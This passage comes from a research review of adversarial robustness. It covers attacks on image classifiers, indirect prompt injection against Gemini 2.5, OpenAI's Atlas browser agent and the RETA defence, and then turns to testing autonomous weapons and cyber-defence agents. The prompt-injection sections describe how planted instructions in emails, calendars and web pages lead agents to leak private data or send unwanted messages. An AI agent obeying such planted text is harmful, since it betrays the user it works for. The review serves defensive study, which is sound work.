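A wider test by Dai and colleagues gave less encouraging results. They trained each classifier on one attack and tested it on twelve, counting a picture as correct only if the classifier got it right under every attack. Without a penalty, the classifiers scored 0.1% or 1.3%, depending on which attack they had trained on. The best score with a penalty was 8.4%, from a version that used random noise, but that classifier's accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 85.5% to 78.0%.

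Updating a classifier took less time than training it from scratch but left it slightly less robust. Dai and colleagues say that each of their updates is more than three times as fast as training from scratch, which matters when an attack is already in use. Over the whole sequence of four attacks, their penalty saved no time compared with a simpler update, which trains on whichever known attack does the most damage to each picture. Both took about 27 hours, and the classifier withstood all four attacks on 34.9% of pictures with the penalty and 36.0% with the simpler update. Training from scratch on the most damaging attack reached 37.4% but took 61 hours.

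### Gemini and hidden instructions

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read a user's email or edit a calendar. The text it retrieves goes into the same input as the user's request, and current models do not reliably separate the two. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in an email, document or web page that the agent will read. An agent asked to summarise an inbox might then forward private messages to the attacker.

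*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how a Google DeepMind team hardened Gemini 2.5. The team automatically generated thousands of successful attacks and paired them with responses that ignored the planted instruction and did what the user had asked. They trained the model on these pairs and also used reinforcement learning.

The first test used 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against the previous model, Gemini 2.0. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 18%. In the second test, three automated methods generated new attacks against Gemini 2.5. Two write in ordinary language, and the third adds strings of meaningless text. An attack succeeded if it made the agent pass on a fictitious passport number from the conversation. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar.

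| Task | Attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Ordinary language, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Ordinary language, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Meaningless text | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | Ordinary language, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Ordinary language, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Meaningless text | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' average success rate over the six tests fell from 89% to 42%, so the retrained model was harder to attack. But an attacker can choose the best method, which still worked in more than half of the email tests and nearly all of the calendar tests. That method also took fewer queries to develop than it had against Gemini 2.0. The team acknowledges that it would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without the fresh attacks.

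The 18% and 94.6% figures do not come from a controlled comparison. The old attacks involved five other tools and more kinds of private data, and attacks tuned to one model may work less well on its successor even without defensive training. Gemini 2.5 is also a more capable model, which the team thinks may have made it easier to attack in ordinary language.

Unlike the retrained robots that lost much of their skill, Gemini 2.5 showed no noticeable loss of general ability. But a far simpler defence than retraining worked better in the calendar task. After the retrieved text, the team added a warning not to reveal private information. With the warning alone, TAP attacks developed against that defence succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0. On Gemini 2.5, TAP attacks succeeded 94.6% of the time without the warning and 6.2% with it. Most of the protection in this test therefore seems to come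 from the warning, although such a warning could also stop the agent from sharing information the user wants shared.

New attacks developed against a defended model were sometimes weaker than old ones developed against the undefended model. The team tested eight added defences on Gemini 2.0 against each of the three attack methods, for 24 combinations. The new attacks did at least as well as the old ones in 16 of these. The old attacks did better in the other eight, perhaps because the defence gave the new search poor feedback without removing the weakness. Some of the Go adversaries also stalled against victims that a later adversary beat. A careful tester would therefore run both old and new attacks and report the result that is worst for the defence.

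### OpenAI's browser agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a loop closer to the one in Go. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the Atlas browser's agent, which can read web pages, click and type for a user. The company then retrained the agent on the attacks that worked and released the new version to all Atlas users. It intends to keep repeating this process.

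The learned attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. The learned attacker has an advantage over outside attackers because it can read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to users.

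OpenAI's account gives no attack success rates from before or after the retraining. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, the updated agent detected the planted instruction in an attempted attack and flagged it to the user, but an OpenAI spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks. The account is good evidence that a learned attacker can find new weaknesses, but it doesn't show how much the retraining helped. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and aims to make attacks more difficult and costly.

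### A defence that held up better

The strongest evidence in favour of retraining comes from He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. Their method, RETA, grew out of an earlier attempt to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the output of a single learned attacker, which had settled on two ways of presenting its instructions. After the training, the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, but the average over five such families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. The researchers' conclusion that the training failed to improve robustness to unfamiliar strategies is therefore too harsh, although a fresh attacker still succeeded in 40% of cases.

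RETA changes how both the attacker and the agent are trained. It rewards the attacker for succeeding and for finding strategies unlike those already in its collection. The agent learns to check before each action whether it follows from the user's request. It earns rewards for refusing the planted task, completing the user's own task, and reasoning properly about the difference.

The check is useful because the attacker cannot change what the user asked for, no matter how they rewrite the planted text. But RETA's check is learned, unlike the hard-coded rule that stopped the passing exploit against KataGo, and the agent does not always act on it. In some of the remaining failures, the agent correctly described an instruction as untrusted and then carried it out.

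The researchers tested the finished agents with six kinds of adaptive attack, including the learned attacker from the failed attempt. The table shows average success rates. MetaSecAlign is an earlier defence that also relies on training.

| Defence | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| MetaSecAlign | 12.5% | 5.00% |
| RETA | 2.92% | 3.75% |

The most successful attack worked in only 7.5% of cases on Qwen and 5.0% on Llama. Without an attack, the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed fell slightly, from 61.9% to 60.8% on Qwen and from 48.5% to 45.4% on Llama. RETA also did well on two other collections of tasks with different tools, though only against attacks that did not adapt.

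Much of the improvement appears to come from variety in the training attacks. The hardest adaptive attack succeeded in 50% of cases against the Qwen agent trained only on a fixed set of attacks, 17.5% when the agent trained on attacks that RETA's attacker had found, and 7.5% with the full method. This fits the explanation that the Go victims trained on too few kinds of ring. RETA trained its attacker only against the undefended model, so these gains did not require repeated rounds of attack and retraining.

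However, the tests were small, with only 40 cases per attack on each model. A 7.5% success rate therefore means three successes, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 20%. The researchers chose cases in which the undefended model was already vulnerable, which should have made the test harder for the defended models. Even so, the six attacks succeeded on average only 32% of the time against undefended Qwen and 14% against undefended Llama, whereas the best attack on undefended Gemini 2.0 succeeded almost every time. Attacks this weak may miss flaws that stronger ones would find.

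He and colleagues report that successful attacks took a median of 19 attempts to develop against Qwen and 11 against MetaSecAlign. But RETA's average corresponds to only seven successes in 240 trials, and an "attempt" means something different for each attack method. A more convincing test would give a new attacker far more time against the finished agent, as the Go researchers did.

### Do more capable models resist better?

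Hidden instructions may still work as models improve. A better model may recognise more tricks, but it also follows instructions better, including an attacker's. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that models with better instruction-following are sometimes easier to attack, and warns against mistaking a model's lack of ability for security.

In the RETA study, before any defence, fixed attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time on Qwen and 13.5% on Llama, which has about twice as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The lower rate may not be due to Llama's size. Llama also completed fewer ordinary tasks, so it may have resisted some attacks only because it couldn't carry out the attacker's task either. The models come from different developers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

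The attacker's resources grow too. OpenAI builds its automated attacker from its most advanced models and expects it to improve as they do. At the cheaper end, the Gemini team could develop a highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash for less than $10. To find out whether size favours the defender, researchers would have to compare models of the same design at several sizes and measure how quickly the computing needed for attack and for defence rises. If a larger model takes twice as much computing to attack but ten times as much to harden, it is no better protected relative to the computing used to defend it.

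### A harder problem to define and measure

Rando and colleagues argue that securing language models is a less clearly defined problem than securing image classifiers was, and is harder to solve and evaluate. For an image classifier, researchers could state in one sentence the attacker's goal, the limit on changes to each pixel and the measure of success. A language model accepts almost any text, so the pixel limit has no natural equivalent. Success is also often a matter of judgement, for example when the attacker wants a "harmful" answer. Researchers commonly use another language model as the judge, but that judge can be wrong, and an attack or defence may fool it.

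Their criticism applies only partly to the agents described here. A program can check whether an agent sent a passport number to an attacker, and the tests of Gemini and RETA both used checks of this kind. But the range of possible attacks is still open-ended, and it is hard to show that a defence doesn't harm an agent's ordinary work, because people use agents for far more than the 97 ordinary tasks in the RETA study.

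Rando and colleagues raise two further difficulties. Companies update their models without announcing it, so outsiders may be unable to repeat a test on the same version. The second is that, as of their writing in 2025, people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs for language models, whereas automated methods had overtaken people for images. OpenAI's learned attacker later found strategies that its human testers had missed, but it may still have missed some that they would have found.

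Rando and colleagues also set out a more hopeful view, held by some researchers. Preventing a model from ever doing one forbidden thing may be simpler than getting a classifier to label every altered picture correctly. Defences that each work most of the time may also be enough when a system has several of them.

Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to understand these failures work on narrow, well-defined problems, where they can at least measure progress. Go is such a problem, and the KataGo results suggest that defining a problem clearly makes failures easier to see but does not prevent them.

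## How are military autonomous systems tested against adaptive opponents before fielding?

Since 2012, US policy has required the armed forces to test autonomous weapons for use against enemies who adapt. The policy does not specify how hard the testers must try to beat the weapon, and the Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI excludes reinforcement learning. Few test results are public, and the most detailed come from an October 2026 study of software that defends a computer network. The researchers trained new attackers against finished defenders and retrained one defender to resist them, but they did not report a new attack on the retrained defender.

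### What the US directive requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the main US policy on weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must be tested realistically before they enter service.

The Department of Defense has changed its wording on adaptive enemies once. In the original 2012 directive, it wrote that testing would "ensure" that the weapons function as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries". In the 2023 version, it wrote that testing must "provide sufficient confidence" of this, and described the adversaries as "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, calls the first change a softening. That change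 also makes the requirement more realistic, because no test can ensure that every possible attack will fail.

The phrase about countermeasures serves as a threat model. It lets testers ignore attacks that no enemy could carry out, such as pushing on any joint of a robot with any force. But somebody has to decide which countermeasures are practicable, which is hard before anyone has searched for them. Few people would have listed the cyclic attack as a practical way to beat KataGo before Pelrine learned to do it by hand.

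The armed services must also design weapons that use AI to be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming attacks. A modified weapon needs new approval if the expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials first considered.

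Under the directive, approval is therefore valid only for a certain range of opponents. However, the rule requiring new approval applies to modified weapons. If only the enemy changes, it is up to the services and test officials to notice that the "operational environment" has changed enough to require more testing.

The directive's policy section and list of responsibilities do not specify how much computing power, how many practice engagements or what access to the weapon's software an attacker should get in a test. They also do not require anyone to train an attacker after the developers have finished the defence. A test team could do both under the directive, but a much weaker test might also satisfy it.

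The Pentagon last updated its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text appears to be public. The memorandum's aims include fielded systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

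In a letter about the directive that month, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon was balancing rapid adoption against the danger of foreign manipulation meant to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. Such manipulation is the military version of an adversarial policy, because an enemy without a better weapon could still provoke the American one into a disastrous mistake.

### How the requirement becomes a test

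The Pentagon uses developmental testing to help engineers find faults while they are building a system, and operational testing to check whether the finished system works in realistic conditions. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, such as photographs marked with the vehicles they show.

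The manual "does not apply to reinforcement learning", and the Pentagon intends to update it when procedures for such systems mature. A weapon trained by reinforcement learning would still need testing under Directive 3000.09, but its testers could not rely on this manual for procedures. The warnings from research on learned attackers apply most directly to agents trained this way.

For the systems it does cover, the manual relies heavily on held-back data. Developers and testers share one test dataset, and the testers keep a second, independent dataset to themselves. The second must contain no examples from the first or from training, and must include unfamiliar conditions. It should also grow over time.

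This protects well against a developer who tunes a network to a known test. It is less useful for testing how the network would handle an enemy, because the examples are new to the network but not chosen to exploit its particular weaknesses. Vinitsky and colleagues tested their robots in a similar way, against adversaries from other training runs.

The manual directs testers to measure robustness to adversarial inputs, and their evaluation of an AI model "may include" its performance under adversarial attack. The procedures for testing models do not specify whether testers should use existing attacks or design new ones against the finished model, or what resources the attacker should have. Two programmes could therefore report success under adversarial attack after tests of very different difficulty.

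Developmental testers have their own guidance, including the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025). Jordan and Sparrow (2025) explain in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a presentation of the first guidebook, that instructions and manuals set the Pentagon's requirements, while guidebooks supply the detail. A guidebook can recommend testing against a fresh attacker, but a binding requirement would normally have to come from an instruction or manual.

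Testing is difficult partly because the methods are new. On its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the Department of Defense describes the necessary tools as "still emerging". The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, notes that testers can use threats uncovered by red teams, which are groups that play the enemy. These threats make useful tests, but once developers have repaired the system against one, it becomes a fixed attack that does not adapt to the repair.

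The Pentagon has more experience with live attackers in computer security, where red teams try to break into working systems. It also released a new manual on cyber developmental testing in early 2026 (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*). However, an enemy can fool a weapon without breaking into its software, just as the adversarial blocker made a simulated runner fall over without tampering with the runner's code.

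Britain's closest equivalent is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy on dependable AI. It makes project teams responsible for managing an AI system's risks throughout its life, and riskier systems get closer scrutiny. It mainly covers how the ministry assesses those risks and who accepts them. It does not appear to require testing against an attacker trained after the defence, or to set a budget for one.

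### Who does the testing

Directive 3000.09 requires the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to judge whether the weapons the director's office oversees have met the standards for testing in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". The office oversees operational tests independently of the people buying the weapon. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support.

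The cut reduced the number of people who can judge whether the opponent in a test plan is any good. It did not directly halve the amount of testing, because the armed services have their own agencies to run operational tests. Adversarial testing of AI probably needs more scrutiny of the opponent than most tests do, since a system can do well either because its defence is strong or because the attacker is weak.

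The Pentagon is again changing who tests autonomous systems. In September 2026 Hegseth began Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a central office for unmanned systems will handle technology development and developmental testing, while a joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate proposal would give a new robotics command its own authority over operational testing.

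If the same organisation tests and deploys a system, it could repair exploits sooner after finding them. Its testers could also come under pressure to approve systems the organisation wants to use.

In a letter of 19 October, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders say that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the Pentagon buys in larger numbers. An exercise against a thinking opponent is a better test than a fixed list of attacks if the opponent has enough time to study the system and is allowed to try unusual tactics. Combat is the most realistic test, but by then the weapon is already in use. The letter does not say when operational testing will start.

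The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operation, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor it after deployment. Without monitoring, a military might lose several engagements to the same exploit before recognising it.

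Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, so the missing plans may still come. Staffing is a more immediate problem. As of February 2026, the division that helps teach Pentagon staff about the responsible-AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

Test results for particular weapons are mostly secret. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular system (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). The lack of published tests against new attackers is therefore only weak evidence that none take place, but it also means outsiders cannot check a claim that a weapon has passed such a test.

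### Dogfights against learned opponents

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, has run more open experiments. In its AlphaDogfight Trials, which ended in August 2020, eight teams built agents to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in close combat with guns. The agents first fought opponents supplied by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and then fought each other. The winner, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

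Heron trained its agent by reinforcement learning, reportedly against a league of other agents. This resembles AlphaStar's training, and as with AlphaStar, the agent may still have weaknesses that no member of the league exploited.

The match against the pilot tested skill more than robustness. The simulator gave the agent its opponent's exact position, and the agent could make head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid in ordinary pilot training. The pilot changed his tactics and lasted longer in the final fight, but he had little chance in five fights to find an exploit. A harder test would have been to freeze the agent and train a new opponent to beat it, but DARPA does not appear to have published such a test.

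Air Combat Evolution, a larger DARPA programme, continued this work in real flight. Its agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board who could take control. DARPA reported 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over that period. The flights included the first close-range dogfights between an AI-flown aircraft and a human-flown F-16, which came within 2,000 feet of each other.

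The safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights, which is good evidence that the agents could fly a real aircraft safely near another one. The programme also studied how far pilots trusted the software. But officials declined to say who won, so the public results do not show how well the agents fought, or how well they would have fought against a pilot who had spent months practising against the same version.

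### Attacks on what a system perceives

Another DARPA programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), began in 2019 and focused on defences against inputs designed to mislead a network, such as altered images. It also produced public tools for testing these defences, including Armory, which lets researchers run many combinations of attack and defence under the same conditions.

Public tools are useful because they let people other than a defence's inventor attack it again later, but their results mostly concern perception. A drone might correctly recognise every vehicle in front of it and still follow a decoy into a trap. Similarly, KataGo lost rings of stones even though it had the full board position as input.

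DARPA's SABER program (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), announced in 2025, is closer to an adaptive test of a complete weapon. DARPA wants a dedicated red team that can attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft in several ways at once, including cyber attacks, electronic warfare and physical changes to what the sensors detect. Combining these attacks could expose weaknesses that separate tests miss. For example, the simulated drone that Dash and colleagues trained to resist attacks on one sensor crashed frequently when the attack moved to another.

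No success rates from SABER appear to be public. Even if its red team attacked a system successfully, that would not show whether the repaired system could withstand a new attack.

### A network defender before and after retraining

The cyber-defence study was partly funded by DARPA and comes from a university team, so its numbers are public. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) simulates a company network of 13 machines. An attacker starts on one employee's computer and tries to reach a server that runs a critical service. The defender can look for suspicious activity, set up decoys, remove malicious software or restore a machine to a safe state.

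Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous cyber systems, so it would not apply to such an agent, but the agent faces a problem similar to that of a weapon whose enemy acquires new equipment. The researchers gave the attacker two actions that the defenders had not faced in training. One floods a machine with traffic, which can distract the defender. The other breaks into a machine with a 10% chance of detection instead of the usual 95%.

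The tests used two strong defenders: CardiffUni, which had won a public competition on this network, and KEEP, a newer agent designed to handle networks of different shapes. Both had trained against two scripted attackers, one that heads straight for the critical server and one that takes over each part of the network before moving on. Neither attacker ever disrupted the server when one of these defenders was in place.

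The researchers then froze each defender and trained new attackers against it by reinforcement learning. An attacker rewarded only for damage may seldom get far enough into the network to learn anything, so the researchers used a behaviour tree, a chart of the stages of an attack, to reward progress. When flooding was available, the attacker first had to flood at least three machines. It then earned rewards for breaking into a company server, reaching the critical server and disrupting it repeatedly.

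The study measured success as the share of time steps in which the attacker disrupted the critical server. Each figure comes from 1,000 simulated attacks by the best of four trained attackers. The study examines new capabilities, but the attacker that also observed its current stage in the tree scored 66% against CardiffUni with no new actions. The competition winner was therefore already highly exploitable with the old actions, which its perfect record against the two scripts had not revealed.

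KEEP did better. When attackers had only the original actions, no learned attacker disrupted its server. When they could also use flooding, an attacker trained on the simulator's standard reward still scored 0%, but the one trained with the behaviour tree scored 43%. A tester who tried only the standard-reward attacker would have wrongly concluded that flooding was harmless.

Potteiger and colleagues next retrained KEEP against a mixture of the learned attacker and the two scripts, separately for each set of attacker actions. The table shows its results against the learned attacker. The penalty counts both the damage the attacker does and the disruption the defender causes by restoring machines, so lower is better.

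| Attacker's new actions | Success before retraining | Success after | Penalty before | Penalty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 42.1 | 35.9 |
| Flooding | 43% | 0% | 392.4 | 21.3 |
| Stealthy break-in | 71% | 8% | 757.5 | 55.2 |
| Both | 63% | 0% | 894.1 | 39.7 |

The retraining evidently worked against the attacks it was meant to stop, and it had only a small downside in this simulation. The scripted attackers still never disrupted the server, although they caused between 12% and 67% more penalty than before, a much smaller change than the hundreds of points the retraining saved. The researchers did not retrain CardiffUni because its rule for switching between two policies did not fit their method.

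But the "after" columns show results against the attackers KEEP had just trained on. The study does not report training a new attacker against any retrained version, so it measures resistance to a fixed attack. The Go victims also passed that test in all nine rounds.

Caution is needed here because the behaviour tree rewarded the attacker for one broad plan, which the retrained KEEP may have learned to recognise. An attacker that saved its flooding until just before it struck the critical server would have earned no reward for its earlier progress, so the training was unlikely to find that strategy even if it worked.

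The missing test would not take much computing. Each attacker trained for 500 rounds of 25 simulated attacks, each lasting 100 time steps, for a total of 1.25 million steps, and the team ran all its experiments on a single workstation. Repeating the four training runs against the retrained defender would take about 5 million steps for each set of actions. Half of those runs could use a behaviour tree with the stages in a different order, to check whether KEEP had learned to defend the network or only to interrupt the original plan.

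## What does the evidence suggest for hardening an autonomous weapon?

Nobody appears to have published a test in which developers repeatedly attacked and retrained a real weapon. The case for worrying about one therefore rests on an argument from games and simulated robots:

1. A weapon that runs on a learned policy will still have weaknesses after its developers have retrained it against every attack they could find.
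2. An enemy can discover one of those weaknesses.
3. The enemy can exploit it with real equipment.
4. The enemy can do this often enough to matter before the developers repair it.

The Go experiments are good evidence that weaknesses survive retraining, but much weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because the attackers could practise without limit and losing a game had no consequences for them.

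### Would a weapon have more weaknesses than a Go program?

An autonomous weapon is probably more difficult to make robust by retraining than a Go program. A Go player can only place a stone or pass, while an enemy can hide, jam signals, build decoys or bring in new equipment. KataGo trained under exactly the rules it plays by, but a weapon's simulator only approximates the real world. If the simulator leaves out a detail that an exploit depends on, retraining in it won't reveal the exploit. Developers can seldom test against the enemy's own jammers and radars, so they must model them from the intelligence they have. A wrong guess can matter a great deal. The network defender KEEP, for example, held out against every attacker until attackers could flood machines with traffic.

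Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is this hard to achieve in a self-contained game like Go, it will probably be harder in open-ended applications. That seems right for a weapon whose learned policy makes most of its decisions. But many weapons use learning only for a narrower job, such as recognising a truck, and leave the rest to conventional code. The rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early completely ended the exploit that relied on early passing, and weapon developers can sometimes use a rule to take a decision away from the learned policy too.

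The physical world also rules out some bizarre tactics and makes others dangerous. A simulated blocker could lie on the ground safely, but soldiers who behave strangely to confuse a drone may expose themselves to artillery. Other strange tactics are cheap and safe, such as laying tyres across the wings of parked bombers, as Russia did in 2023. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reports that a senior US military technologist has confirmed that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare sensor images with a stored image. The War Zone had earlier suggested a similar reason for the new paint on Russia's Black Sea warships. Neither account shows whether the tactic worked.

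### Finding a weakness without access to the weapon

The original cyclic adversary played about a million training games, and it could query KataGo's network throughout. No enemy gets that much practice in battle. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian news report, cites a monitoring group that located 130 Ukrainian strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026. At that pace, a million encounters would take almost 650 years. The group surely missed some encounters, but even at a hundred times that pace, the enemy would need more than six years and would lose vehicles throughout.

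However, an enemy who captures a working drone may be able to copy its software and practise on the copy. An enemy who can only watch the drone could build a similar system, learn to beat it, and hope the same attack works on the real one.

Wang and colleagues tested this kind of transfer in Go by playing the adversary they had trained against KataGo, with no further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, compared with 97% against KataGo. The adversary was at a disadvantage because it planned its moves assuming that its opponent would reply as KataGo would. These win rates are low, but human amateurs beat this adversary, so it should not have won any games against such strong programs. An attacker who wins 6% of the time needs about 16 attempts, on average, to get one success to learn from.

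People transferred the attack much more successfully. Pelrine beat Leela Zero by hand even when it used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, and FineArt's code is not public. Once people understood the trap, they could adapt it to a program they had never studied. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could learn an exploit on an open-source system and then use it on a closed one.

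How well an attack would transfer between weapons depends on how much the weapons have in common. The Go programs all play the same game and probably all learned it in much the same way, while two countries' drones may have trained on very different data. Even among versions of KataGo, an attack that beat the 2022 network worked well on a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a much smaller and earlier one. Secrecy therefore makes an enemy's search for an attack slower and more expensive, but protects less against a flaw that many similar systems share.

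### How quickly do armies adapt?

The war in Ukraine gives some idea, although the attackers in the documented cases were engineers and soldiers, not learned policies.

The best-known case is Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation. According to *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (2024), written testimony to a congressional subcommittee, its success rate was 70% when Ukraine first used it and 6% six weeks later. Patt, a former DARPA official, credits his examples from Ukraine to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute in London.

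Other accounts also report the collapse but differ on how quickly it happened. Defense One (2024) quotes Patt saying that the same fall took "a matter of a few months". A Washington Post report in the Sun Journal cites confidential Ukrainian assessments that also describe a decline to below 10% over several months. TurDef, a defence news site, gives the Post's starting figure as more than 50% in early 2023. Ukraine eventually stopped using the shells, according to two artillery commanders cited in a New York Times report in The Japan Times (2024).

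These accounts attribute the misses mainly to Russian jamming of satellite signals. Kyiv Post adds that Ukrainian crews may have caused some of them by skipping slow programming steps, and that some guided munitions that don't use satellite navigation also became less effective, for unclear reasons. The Excalibur case shows that a capable enemy can defeat a precise weapon within weeks or months by ordinary engineering, without anything like a million practice games, but it provides no evidence about adversarial training.

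Patt also writes that a new weapon performs at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear, and that a Ukrainian radio lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming or replacing. Defense One reports his estimate for the radio as three weeks, so his figures are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

The side using the weapon can adapt too. According to Patt, Ukrainian units that can reprogram their own drones achieve about 50% "efficiency", while those that depend on outside companies struggle to reach 20%. Units with programmers may also be better in other ways, so faster updates may not account for the whole difference.

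A simple calculation shows why the speed of updates matters. If a weapon's hit rate fell steadily from 70% to 6% over six weeks and then stayed there, it would average about 13% over six months without updates. An update every six weeks that restored the full 70% would raise the average to 38%, and one every two weeks would raise it to 59%. This assumes that each update works completely and that the enemy takes just as long to defeat each new version. KataGo's patches cast doubt on the second assumption, since the attack on its May 2024 network took much less additional training than the attacks before it.

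Russia's weapons have recovered from some countermeasures, or become less vulnerable to them, through better equipment:

- In August 2026, Militarnyi's *Russia Equips Geran Kamikaze Drones with EW Systems to Counter Interceptors* (2026) described Geran attack drones with jammers on board, which target the video link of the Ukrainian drones sent to intercept them.
- In October, Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reported that Gerans could navigate by stored pictures of the terrain, which makes them less dependent on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam.
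- In December, Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reported researchers' findings that the bombs had improved during the year, which they attribute to modernised satellite equipment.

A case from June 2026 is closer to the laboratory experiments because it apparently involved an attempt to fool a learned image classifier. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* describes Russian military trucks painted in black-and-white stripes. Ukraine was attacking such trucks with the Hornet, an American drone that reportedly uses AI to flag possible targets for an operator to choose from. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the stripes make a truck look unlike the images the classifier trained on. Developers would have to retrain it on thousands of images of striped vehicles,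 and Russia could then change the pattern. A truck with swirls instead of stripes had already appeared.

This resembles iterated adversarial training, with a person choosing the attacks. But there seem to be no public figures on whether the stripes reduced hits. According to Vesti.bg, the Ukrainian publication Defence Express thinks the paint probably makes little difference while human operators choose the targets. An operator using a thermal camera might not notice it.

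### One flaw in a hundred drones

An army could easily copy one trained network to every drone in a fleet, but the drones would then all have the same weaknesses.

Suppose an army sends out 100 drones. In one fleet, each drone has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others. In the other, there is a 5% chance that the enemy has an exploit that defeats all 100, and otherwise none of them fail. Both fleets lose five drones on average, but the risks are very different:

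| | Independent failures | One shared exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 5 drones | 5 drones |
| Standard deviation of the loss | 2.2 | 21.8 |
| Chance of losing none | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance of losing more than 10 | 1.1% | 5% |
| Chance of losing all 100 | about 1 in 10^130 | 5% |

Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. If n drones each fail with probability p, and the correlation between any two drones' failures is ρ, then

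variance of the loss = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With 100 drones, the correlation is multiplied by 99, so even a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 2.2 to 7.2.

Ordinary testing can make the riskier fleet look better. In 100 test flights, the fleet with independent failures will probably lose about five drones, while the fleet with the shared flaw will lose none unless the testers happen to find the exploit. A buyer who compared only these records would choose the fleet with the shared flaw, which the enemy might destroy in a day.

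When drones fail independently, commanders can plan to lose about five in every hundred, week after week. But once an enemy has an exploit that works on all of them, the next hundred drones will fail as well, until somebody repairs the flaw or stops sending them.

### Testing before the weapon enters service

Years of public use did not expose KataGo's weaknesses, which is a good argument for having outsiders attack a system. For a weapon, a separate team could start work once the developers have frozen their defence. The Go attackers trained outside the nine-round loop are a partial precedent, because the researchers who trained them had also built the defence.

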